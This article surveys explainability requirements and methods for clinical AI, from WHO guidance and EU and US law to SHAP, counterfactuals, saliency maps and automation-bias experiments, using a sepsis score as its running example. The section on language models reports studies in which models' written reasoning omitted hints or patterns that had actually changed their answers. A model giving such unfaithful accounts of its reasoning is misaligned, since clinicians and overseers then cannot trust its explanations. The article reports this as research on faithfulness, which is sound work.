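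The WHO guidance is much firmer about testing. Developers should test every algorithm rigorously, under independent oversight, in the setting where clinicians will use it, and check whether performance differs by race, ethnicity, gender, age and other relevant characteristics. The guidance also recommends that regulators require evidence from prospective randomized trials (which assign patients by chance and follow them forward), because testing a system against existing datasets in a laboratory is not enough.

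A well-tested black box therefore seems acceptable if its developers document it properly, regulators can audit it and clinicians stay in control. The guidance treats transparency as one route to intelligibility, and the words "to the extent possible" would be unnecessary if every model had to be interpretable. A strict reader could still object that nobody, including the developers, can follow several hundred trees, so the model isn't intelligible to any intended audience. The text reads like a compromise, written while the wider dispute over whether medicine should accept accurate but opaque models was still open.

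A vendor has a weaker case for not explaining a model that is opaque only because the vendor keeps it secret. The WHO guidance recommends that regulators require disclosure of certain aspects of a system, possibly including its source code, data inputs and analytical approach, while taking account of proprietary rights. If the model is a three-line points table, for example, the vendor would have difficulty claiming that disclosure is impossible.

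### Consent and responsibility

The WHO's principle of autonomy offers patients more than its principle on transparency does. Under the autonomy principle, humans should remain in full control of medical decisions, and doctors should cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment when they seek informed consent. Patients who withhold consent should still receive essential care.

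The guidance illustrates this with a doctor who doesn't understand the system that recommended a drug and dose. It advises doctors to tell patients from the start why they are using AI, how it works, whether it is explainable and what its weaknesses are. A doctor using a black box can follow most of this advice by admitting, "I can't tell you exactly how the program arrived at this dose." The advice goes further than the disclosure rule Rodriguez proposed for American doctors, which would only require them to acknowledge that AI played a meaningful part.

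This works better for a planned treatment than for sepsis, because many sepsis patients are too ill to discuss the software. The hospital could tell patients about the score on admission and explain it again once they recover, but this would inform them without obtaining their consent.

An explanation also matters when a doctor disagrees with the software's output. The guidance says that a doctor can't reason with an algorithm as with a colleague. If the doctor ignores the algorithm, it has added little, but deferring to it may undermine the doctor's authority and accountability. A nurse who could see that lactate had triggered the sepsis alert might remember that the blood sample had sat too long before testing, and order another. If the screen showed only "62%", the nurse would have nothing specific to check.

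Under the principle of responsibility, people need a clear statement of which tasks a system can perform and under what conditions. The guidance also recommends a "human warranty", in which clinicians, patients and designers agree on points where people will supervise the system during development and use. For example, clinicians might check the sepsis score at the bedside and review missed cases each month.

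People harmed by a system should be able to question its decision and obtain redress. The guidance suggests holding everyone involved in developing and deploying a system jointly responsible, without requiring proof of who was at fault. Explanations would then matter less for compensation, because an injured patient would not have to trace the error to a particular decision tree, programmer or nurse.

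### What a nurse, a patient and a ministry would learn

For the sepsis score, the nurse's information should fit on the alert screen and in a short training session. It should include what the 62% means, how often the score misses sepsis, and the fact that the nurse can overrule it. If a post-hoc method lists lactate as the largest contributor, the nurse should know that this is an approximation. Otherwise, a tentative explanation of the model's trees could seem as reliable as the laboratory result.

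A recovering patient might hear:

> A computer program warned the nurse that you might have a serious infection. It used your blood test, pulse and temperature. It is sometimes wrong, so the nurse examined you and a doctor decided that you needed antibiotics. The blood test seems to have affected the warning most, but we can't follow every step the program took.

The WHO's advice on consent encourages telling patients when an explanation is incomplete. A patient who reads poorly or speaks another language should get the same information aloud or through an interpreter. Publishing it only on the hospital's website wouldn't be enough.

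A health ministry considering the score for every public hospital needs far more information, including the origin of the training records, the trial results, the error rates for different groups and the developers' account of how they built the model. It might also want the source code. If rural clinics can't measure lactate quickly, the ministry should find out how the score performs without it, because a tool that works only in large city hospitals could widen existing differences in care.

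### What later WHO texts changed

The WHO's next major text, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023), dealt mainly with records and testing. It came from a working group of regulators, policymakers, academics and industry representatives that the WHO had set up with the ITU. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *key considerations for regulation of artificial intelligence for health*, lists six topics and 18 recommendations, with documentation and transparency first.

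Developers should specify the system's medical purpose in advance and record how they built it. Medical Dialogues' *Regulatory Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* gives the selection of datasets, reference standards and parameters as examples of what to record. A reference standard is whatever developers treat as the correct answer when they test a model. For the sepsis score, this could be the diagnosis at discharge or the judgment of two specialists who reread the chart. The choice can change the reported accuracy because doctors often disagree about who had sepsis.

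The WHO's 2023 recommendations don't include explaining each output. They expand on the third principle's requirement for transparency but not on its requirement for intelligibility, so a vendor of the averaged trees could follow all of them. This suits regulators, who can inspect a development record more easily than they can judge whether an explanation accurately describes how a model works.

The WHO's *Guidance on large multi-modal models*, published in January 2024 and updated in 2025, covers models that can accept several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce outputs of other kinds. The WHO warns that these models' responses may appear human-like and authoritative. The risks it lists for diagnosis include false or incomplete answers, automation bias and the loss of professional skills.

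The WHO's 2024 guidance keeps the six principles unchanged, but explainability is harder to apply to models that can write convincing reasons for a wrong answer. The guidance lists answers with step-by-step reasoning as a potential benefit in medical education, but not in diagnosis. Even for students, it warns of automation bias and of errors that undermine their training. It therefore offers little support for a hospital to treat such reasoning as proof of explainability.

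The guidance also divides responsibility among the developer of the general model, the provider that adapts it for health care and the deployer that puts it to use. Each makes decisions that affect the next. Some duties have to fall on the developer, because a hospital can't disclose training data it has never seen. The WHO says voluntary commitments by technology companies could reduce some risks in the short term, but are no substitute for government oversight.

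Governments should require independent audits after release when organizations deploy such a model on a large scale, and the auditors should publish the results broken down by type of user. The UN Innovation Network's summary adds that governments should offer public computing power and datasets to developers who agree to follow ethical principles. A ministry could use that arrangement to obtain documentation from a company that would otherwise refuse, although the largest developers are the least likely to need public computing power.

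The three texts still form the core of the WHO's policy, according to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025). The WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* also lists a framework for generating evidence about AI-based devices and briefs on traditional medicine and on sexual and reproductive health. The evidence framework is the most relevant to clinical models because it covers their training, validation and evaluation.

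The WHO's European office has mostly studied whether countries are ready for AI in health. In November 2025 it published a survey of 50 of the region's 53 countries. Of these, 32 were using AI-assisted diagnosis, but only four had a national strategy specifically for AI in health. Fewer than one in ten had standards on who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The results suggest that many governments had not yet turned the 2021 principle on responsibility into law, but the survey set no new standard of explainability.

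### Legal force and use by governments

The WHO's AI guidance is advice and creates no legal duties by itself, unlike the 2003 convention on tobacco control, which member states adopted as a binding agreement. A sepsis patient can't sue a hospital for breaching the guidance's third principle. The principle could become binding if a country wrote it into law or a ministry put it in a purchase contract, but the duty would then come from the law or the contract.

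WHO claims even less authority for the 2023 document, which it describes as a resource that is "not intended as guidance, as a regulatory framework or policy." Because the document sets no rules, it gives vendors no basis for advertising a product as "WHO-compliant."

The clearest documented reuse of the WHO's 2021 guidance is by another UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which develops technical standards. In June 2022 an ITU focus group approved the text as one of its own deliverables. But according to the ITU edition, the agency's formal recommendations should cite it only in their bibliographies. The focus group therefore brought the principles to a wider audience but did not make any of them a technical requirement.

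The WHO's influence on national rules is harder to establish. The Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, had a member in the WHO's expert group and issued its own ethical guidelines on health-care AI in 2023. The shared membership makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show that India adopted the WHO's position on explainability, because both groups could have drawn on the same earlier work in medical ethics. EU and US legislators had their own reasons for regulating transparency, and the third principle refers to data protection laws that already required explanations of automated decisions.

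### Criticisms and replies

The main criticism of the third principle is that it is too vague to enforce. It doesn't specify how much information is "sufficient", how faithful an explanation must be or how much accuracy a hospital may give up for a clearer model. One vendor could publish a 60-page technical report and another a single page of plain language, both in good faith, and nobody could say for certain which had complied.

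Brent Mittelstadt made a broader version of this argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Medicine can work with general principles because doctors have a duty to their patients, a long professional history, methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can discipline them. AI developers mostly lack these. The argument applies well to the company that builds the sepsis score and less well to the hospital that uses it, where the doctors and nurses already answer to licensing boards.

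The WHO's members range from countries with large device regulators to countries with almost none, so one detailed test would probably suit few of them. The 2021 guidance has an annex of practical considerations for developers, ministries and health-care institutions, which includes questions such as whether a technology is necessary and whether the setting is appropriate. A purchasing committee could use these questions to reject a bad product. But two committees could answer them differently about the same product, and the annex has no criteria for which answers are acceptable.

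The later texts answer the criticism better for transparency than for explainability. An inspector can check whether a vendor documented its datasets and reference standard and tested the score outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. The WHO has set no comparable check for whether a nurse understood an alert or a patient understood a doctor's explanation.

The recommended evidence may also be more than poorer countries can obtain. A small ministry might have no staff who can review source code and no money for a randomized trial. The 2024 guidance partly allows for this by recommending that governments assign a regulator to assess these models as resources permit. Countries could share assessments, but a trial in Geneva wouldn't show how the sepsis score performs in a district hospital in Malawi.

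Privacy International, which reviewed a draft at the WHO's request, calls the report thorough overall in *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance* and hopes that governments will use it, but wants more done to challenge the assumption that AI will necessarily bring benefits. The guidance does tell institutions to ask whether they need a system at all. They should ask this before requesting explanations, because even if a hospital can explain a sepsis score perfectly, it might have saved more patients by spending the money on another night nurse.

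## Can explanation methods supply what the rules ask for?

Explanation methods can supply much of what the rules call for when a model is simple. When a model is complex, they still produce a number, a picture or a paragraph, but it may not accurately describe what the model did. None of the rules prescribes a method, so vendors can choose among several that explain different things.

### The sepsis score as a formula

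Suppose the vendor publishes the sepsis score as a formula. It calculates the patient's log-odds, a scale on which 0 is a 50% risk, positive numbers are higher risks and negative numbers are lower ones:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × (lactate − 1) + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.5 × (temperature − 37)

For a baseline patient with a lactate of 1, a heart rate of 80 and a temperature of 37 °C, every bracketed term is zero, so the log-odds are −4, which is a risk of just under 2%.

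A new patient has a lactate of 4, a heart rate of 120 and a temperature of 39 °C. The three terms add 2.4, 1.2 and 1.0 to the log-odds, bringing the total to 0.6. The standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), gives a risk of about 65%, which is above the 50% threshold, so the alert goes off.

### Dividing the credit

The three terms are already a feature attribution, in which lactate accounts for slightly more than half of the difference between this patient and the baseline patient. But the attribution depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline patient's lactate were 2, this patient's lactate would contribute only 1.6, even though the patient and the model would be the same.

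Percentages are harder to divide among the inputs, because each input's share depends on the order in which they change. If only the lactate rises to 4, the risk goes from 2% to 17%, an increase of 15 percentage points. If the heart rate and temperature have already risen, the same change in lactate takes the risk from 14% to 65%, an increase of about 50 points.

Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a gain fairly among people who had cooperated to produce it. Three inputs have six possible orders, and the average contributions are about 33 percentage points for lactate, 16 for heart rate and 14 for temperature. These contributions and the baseline risk add up to the 65%.

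SHAP, the most popular software for this, applies the same idea to any model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives its basic equation: the prediction for one patient equals the model's average prediction plus one SHAP value for each input. Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the software usually has to take shortcuts.

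The effect of one input can also depend on another. Suppose the vendor finds that a high lactate is more dangerous in a patient with a fever and adds another term to the formula: 0.2 × (lactate − 1) × (temperature − 37). For this patient the term adds 1.2, and the risk rises to 86%. The 1.2 appears only when both inputs are high, so whichever of the two comes later in an order gets all of it. Each comes later in half of the six orders, so the Shapley values give each input 0.6 of the 1.2.

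| Input | Share of log-odds, original formula | Share with the interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Heart rate | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total above baseline | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The equal split is reasonable, but it is easy to misread. A normal lactate would have lowered the log-odds by 3.6, because it would also have removed the whole interaction term. A nurse might take lactate's share, 3.0, to be that reduction. In a patient with the same lactate and no fever, lactate's share would be 2.4.

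Günther and colleagues give an example of such misreadings. A doctor uses a model that predicts chronic heart disease, and the SHAP value for a 43-year-old patient's age is −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that risk rises with age in general. For one model, a plot of the patient's 50 closest neighbors seemed to confirm this, since the SHAP values for age rose with age. But when the researchers raised the patient's age and kept the other inputs fixed, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows only the SHAP values for age, but the values for other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age.

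None of this can happen in an additive model, where each input has its own separate effect. The original sepsis formula is additive on the log-odds scale, so on that scale its shares show exactly what would happen if an input changed.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation starts from the alert threshold. The patient's log-odds are 0.6 above it, and each unit of lactate adds 0.8, so a lactate below 3.25 would have prevented the alert. Either a heart rate below 100 or a temperature below 37.8 °C would also have prevented it. All three statements are true, and the hospital or its software has to choose which to give. With the interaction term, the lactate would have had to be below 2.5.

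These statements describe the model, not the disease. A drug that lowered the temperature to 37.5 °C would prevent the alert in the original formula but leave the infection untreated. Someone who hears that "a lower temperature would have avoided the alert" could easily mistake it for medical advice.

Even a description of the model can mislead when the model is complex. People who hear that a lactate below 3.25 would have avoided the alert will assume that 2.9 would have avoided it too, and that the statement still holds if the heart rate changes slightly. Günther and colleagues show that both kinds of assumption can fail for a random forest, a model built like the averaged decision trees. In principle, the trees could produce no alert at a lactate of 3.2 but produce one again at 2.9. The nurse cannot tell from the explanation whether the model behaves this way.

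LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model around one patient with a simpler one. It generates several thousand made-up patients who differ from the real one, runs the model on all of them, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the patients closest to the real one. LIME would recover the slopes 0.8, 0.03 and 0.5 if applied to the log-odds of the original sepsis formula. With the interaction term added, the slope for lactate would be about 1.2 near this patient, but 0.8 near a patient without a fever.

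LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares look alike on a bar chart but mean different things. Heart rate has by far the smallest slope because one extra beat per minute barely changes the score. It still contributed more to this patient's score than temperature did, because the patient's heart rate was 40 beats per minute above the baseline. The output of the averaged trees moves in jumps, so the slope LIME reports for them also depends partly on how different the invented patients are from the real one.

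### Whether the attributions match the model

Attributions for a complex model are hard to check because nobody knows in advance each input's true share of the output. One approach is to build artificial data for which the right answer is known. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested several attribution methods on such data and on real income and credit data, and found that no method was best in every setting. It warns against choosing a method by reputation, because the result may be plausible but inaccurate.

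Another approach compares models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that equally accurate models of different types can have different SHAP attributions, even after the researchers ruled out chance variation in training. For example, a vendor could have two versions of the sepsis score that both give a patient 65%, with SHAP attributing the score mainly to lactate in one and mainly to heart rate in the other. Each attribution might describe its model correctly, but a doctor would be mistaken to treat either one as a finding about the patient.

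The most general result is a mathematical proof in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), which calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model behaves. The proof shows that common methods, including counterfactuals, are not informative without some assumption about the model. Counterfactuals become informative, for instance, if the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate. *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions* (NeurIPS, 2026), the abstract of a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, draws the legal conclusion that this result calls into question the use of post-hoc explanations for complex models.

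The proofs concern what an explanation guarantees by itself. A vendor who has tested the trees and found that they behave smoothly around most patients can still give a useful explanation, but has to supply the test result too. Günther and colleagues propose doing so on an "explanation card". A card for the sepsis alert might state that a lactate below 3.25 would have avoided the alert as long as the heart rate was no higher than 120 and the temperature no higher than 39 °C. For SHAP, their card adds a band showing how much the prediction actually changes when one input changes. If the band is very wide, the doctor knows not to rely on the plot.

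### Heat maps on medical images

Software that reads scans takes pixels as input rather than a short list of variables. A saliency map colors the parts of the image that most affected the output. The simplest version measures, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, works from a later stage of the neural network and produces a blurrier patch of color.

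*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognize anything and should therefore have changed the maps completely. The simple pixel maps and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation produces attractively sharp maps, but they hardly changed when the researchers randomized the network's upper layers, so the method was behaving much like a program that traces the edges in a picture.

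Arun and colleagues (2021) ran similar checks on eight methods, using chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They tested whether each method's maps found the abnormality, changed when the network was randomized, and stayed similar when the researchers retrained the network or used a different one. All eight methods failed at least one test.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven explanation methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located the findings significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. When a map misses a finding, a radiologist cannot tell from that map alone whether it misrepresents the network or correctly shows that the network relied on the wrong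 part of the image, such as a label that one hospital prints on its films.

### Models that need no separate explanation

With an inherently interpretable model, the explanation is the model itself, so the two cannot disagree. The best-known medical example comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model was made of readable rules and included a rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken that care away.

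The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which scored 0.86, while a simple formula of the same kind as the sepsis score got 0.77. These figures are how often each model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers rejected the network because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma, and they could not find out what else it had learned.

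Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model gives each input its own curve, which a doctor can view as a graph, and adds a few terms for pairs of inputs. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients it scored 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time the researchers could see the term and remove it.

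The case shows that interpretability can help someone with medical knowledge find errors in a model. The asthma rule could not be recognized as wrong from the arithmetic alone. The small difference in accuracy comes from one set of records with a few dozen inputs, so it doesn't show that curves could replace a neural network that reads scans.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain itself in ordinary English, which makes it the most appealing source of explanations for patients and busy nurses. Asked about the sepsis patient, it might write that the high lactate and fast heart rate suggest poor blood supply to the tissues. This explanation is medically sound but may have little to do with how the model produced its answer. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* warns that such explanations can be persuasive but unfaithful to the model.

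Researchers can test this by changing something in the question and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then picked "A" more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

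In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues took medical exam questions, altered one fact about the patient at a time, such as a symptom, and measured how much the model's answers changed. They then compared these effects with the facts the model's explanations presented as important. In some cases the explanations were misleading about which facts had affected the answers.

Another 2025 study, by Suhana Bedi and colleagues in JAMA Network Open, tested models' reasoning rather than their explanations. The researchers took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should still have chosen the new option. Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 percentage points across six models, and it fell least in the two built for step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that the models had relied partly on recognizing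 familiar answers. If so, a written chain of medical logic would overstate the role of reasoning in their answers.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these percentages are out of date, but better medical accuracy does not by itself make an explanation faithful. A hospital that wants to rely on written reasons should ask for a test like Matton's on the model it is buying.

### Matching the methods to the legal tests

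Three of the legal tests depend most directly on explanation methods: the GDPR's "logic involved", the reviewable basis that the FDA exemption requires, and the interpretable output that Article 13 of the AI Act requires.

| Method | GDPR: logic involved | FDA exemption: reviewable basis | AI Act: interpretable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Strong, once someone puts it into plain language | Strong, but the developer must still describe the data and test results | Strong, with instructions |
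| SHAP or LIME | Can show which data counted most, if the result is faithful | Can identify the key variables for this patient | Useful if the provider explains how to read it |
| Counterfactual | Can show how different data would have changed the result | Weak, because it gives no evidence that the advice is sound | Shows how close the patient was to the threshold |
| Saliency map | Seldom relevant if a radiologist decides | Not relevant, because software that analyzes images cannot be exempt | Shows where to look but not what the software found there |
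| Language model's stated reasons | Weak unless tests show that they reflect the real process | Cited sources can help if the doctor can check them | Easy to read, with a risk of false confidence |

The GDPR test is the hardest for post-hoc methods to meet, because the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the explanation must set out the procedure and principles actually applied. An attribution that sounds right but doesn't reflect what the model did would fail. The hospital only has to explain the model it used, so it doesn't matter that an equally accurate model would have had different attributions.

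The CJEU also requires the explanation to be concise, and a short account of a complicated model has to leave things out. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows mathematically that every model has a minimum length for an explanation that stays within a given margin of error. If a regulator sets both a maximum length and a maximum error, it may be impossible to meet both for some models. The GDPR sets neither limit, so a court can accept a short explanation that is approximately right, but it cannot easily tell a good approximation from a bad one without an expert.

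For the FDA exemption, a SHAP chart could supply the key variables missing from the agency's mammogram example, but not the missing details about the data. The FDA sets no standard of faithfulness, so an unchecked chart might be enough.

Several researchers have tried to work out what the law requires of an explanation method. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined company directors' duties, data protection, product safety and liability under European and partly German law. They concluded that each field needs different properties and that current methods don't fully meet the needs of any field, mainly because the methods are not reliably correct and don't show how certain they are. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) offers a way to compare methods. A legal expert on the team translated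 the Act into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, marked each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and used these to rank the methods. The ranking depends on that expert's reading of the Act, which regulators have not yet confirmed.

A later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most research meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles essay on the right to an explanation. Part of the reason may be that computer scientists seldom define what they are trying to achieve, which leaves lawyers with nothing to compare with the statute. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% gave any formal definition of its goal.

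### The "regulatory fiction" objection

Some critics think better methods would not solve the problem. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the person learns nothing useful. Developers designed most of these methods to help engineers find faults. When Górski and colleagues showed lawyers text in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered most, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts also found technical explanations hard to understand and short of information they needed.

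Górski instead proposes "justifiable AI", which would give the person the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, much as a judge gives reasons without describing what went on in their brain. *An Uninterpretable Right* also describes a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning, and argues that this makes rights to an explanation misleading.

The argument fits some of medicine well. A doctor can give the sepsis patient an outcome justification, such as "You had a fever and a high lactate, so our protocol called for antibiotics." For most patients, this is more useful than a bar chart.

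But a justification can be convincing yet unrelated to the real reason for a decision, as can happen when an insurer's reviewer accepts a prediction and then searches the chart for support. If the sepsis score had learned to rank asthma patients as safe, a well-written justification would have hidden the error. Górski argues only that technical explanations are not enough, which is more defensible than proposing to drop them. The paper also concerns consumer credit, where EU law now gives borrowers a right to an explanation whenever automated processing is involved in assessing them, a broader right than patients have.

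The objection will soon matter in the United States too. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Colorado re-enacted its AI law in May 2026 as SB 26-189, which requires explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

### Showing that a decision was wrong

The CJEU tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, so an explanation should help a patient find out whether the decision was mistaken. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove that popular methods do this poorly. They examined counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Anchors finds a simple rule under which the output almost always stays the same. For the original sepsis formula, such a rule could be "lactate at least 4, heart rate at least 120 and temperature at least 37.8 °C".

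They assumed that the person's intuition is correct and conflicts with the explanation. For example, LIME might report that a higher lactate lowered the risk of sepsis, which a doctor would reject. This conflict proves only that the model's estimate is wrong for some patient similar to this one. Counterfactuals and Anchors can prove slightly more, namely that some similar patient would get a wrong decision. None of these methods proves that the decision about *this* patient was wrong. Most models make errors somewhere, so the patient gains little from learning of one.

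Freiesleben and colleagues name three stronger kinds of evidence, one of which is a wrong input. If the laboratory had actually reported a lactate of 2.4, the original formula would have given the patient a risk of 34% and no alert. To discover this, patients need to know which data the hospital used and be able to rerun the model with the corrected value. A counterfactual about lactate gives the patient no reason to suspect that the heart rate is another patient's. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise finds counterfactuals a poor way to expose faulty data and suggests letting people test changes of their own.

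Disagreement among equally good models is another kind of evidence. A vendor could train the sepsis score 100 times on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. If 70 versions raise an alert for this patient and 30 do not, the decision depends partly on those arbitrary choices. Under the paper's assumptions, which include correct input data and no reason to prefer one version, there is at least a 30% chance that a version picked at random is wrong about this patient. A vendor could report that figure without explaining how any version works.

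The remaining kind is evidence that the model never received. For example, the patient may have had a seizure shortly before the blood test, which can raise lactate without any infection. Explaining how the score works would not reveal this, because the formula has no input for seizures. Someone has to know about the seizure and have the authority to overrule the score.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. Their argument is most convincing for wrong inputs, because the CJEU recognized people's right to check their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. It is harder to find a right to the results of 99 models that the hospital never used.

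## Do explanations help clinicians judge a model's advice?

Explanations make clinicians more accurate in some experiments, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice. Several rules rely on clinicians to do this, including the FDA's exemption for decision support and the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

Researchers measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose the sepsis alert comes with a chart showing that lactate contributed most to the score. A nurse may like the chart (satisfaction) and rely more on the score because of it (trust). The chart may also make the patient more likely to get the right treatment (accuracy of the final decision) and the nurse more likely to dismiss a false alert (rejection of wrong advice).

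An explanation can help staff make more correct decisions overall even while they reject fewer of the model's wrong results. Suppose the score is right about 90 of 100 patients, and staff follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. They make 77 correct decisions. If an explanation raised those rates to 90% and 80%, they would make 83 correct decisions but follow eight of the ten wrong results instead of five.

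### The JAMA experiment

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested image explanations in an online experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause.

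The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0% on two cases without AI. In six other cases, they also saw a model's predictions, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
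| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so the result is consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one.

The researchers had expected the clinicians to notice the problem. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the explanations showed the model relying on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

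The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and worked online, away from real patients. They also did not specialize in reading X-rays, so radiologists might have understood the explanations better. But specialists gained little from a similar explanation in an experiment described in a 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Seeing the AI's prediction raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain MRI scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

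Clinicians may not use an explanation even when they suspect something is wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive-care physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for simulated sepsis patients, first on their own and then after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look noticeably longer at the explanations shown beside the unsafe ones.

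### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

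| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and radiologists might behave differently with a product they had used for a year. Dratsch's experiment provides the medical evidence for automation bias that the FDA's guidance lacks, but it does not test the agency's claim that the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent.

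Physicians trained to evaluate AI answers can still be misled by incorrect ones. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, led by Ihsan Qazi. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. Half of the physicians were given only accurate suggestions, and they averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half, who were given three suggestions with planted errors, averaged 73.3%.

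In one planted error, the AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, for a woman whose symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. It cited electrical muscle test results that the physicians had never received. A careful reader could have caught the invented results by checking the case notes. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

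Explanations can worsen automation bias by making a wrong answer look well supported. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check independently. The kind of explanation in a sepsis alert therefore matters, because a nurse can check "lactate was 4.2" against the laboratory result in a few seconds but cannot check "lactate added 31 percentage points" at the bedside.

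Clinicians can also read more into an explanation than it contains. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from a British research group, gives the hypothetical example of software that flags a patient's risk of sepsis and names low blood pressure as the largest contributor to its prediction. A doctor will be tempted to treat this as an account of what is happening in the patient's body. If a new heart drug had caused the low blood pressure, that account would be wrong even though the explanation correctly described the model.

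### Explanations from language models

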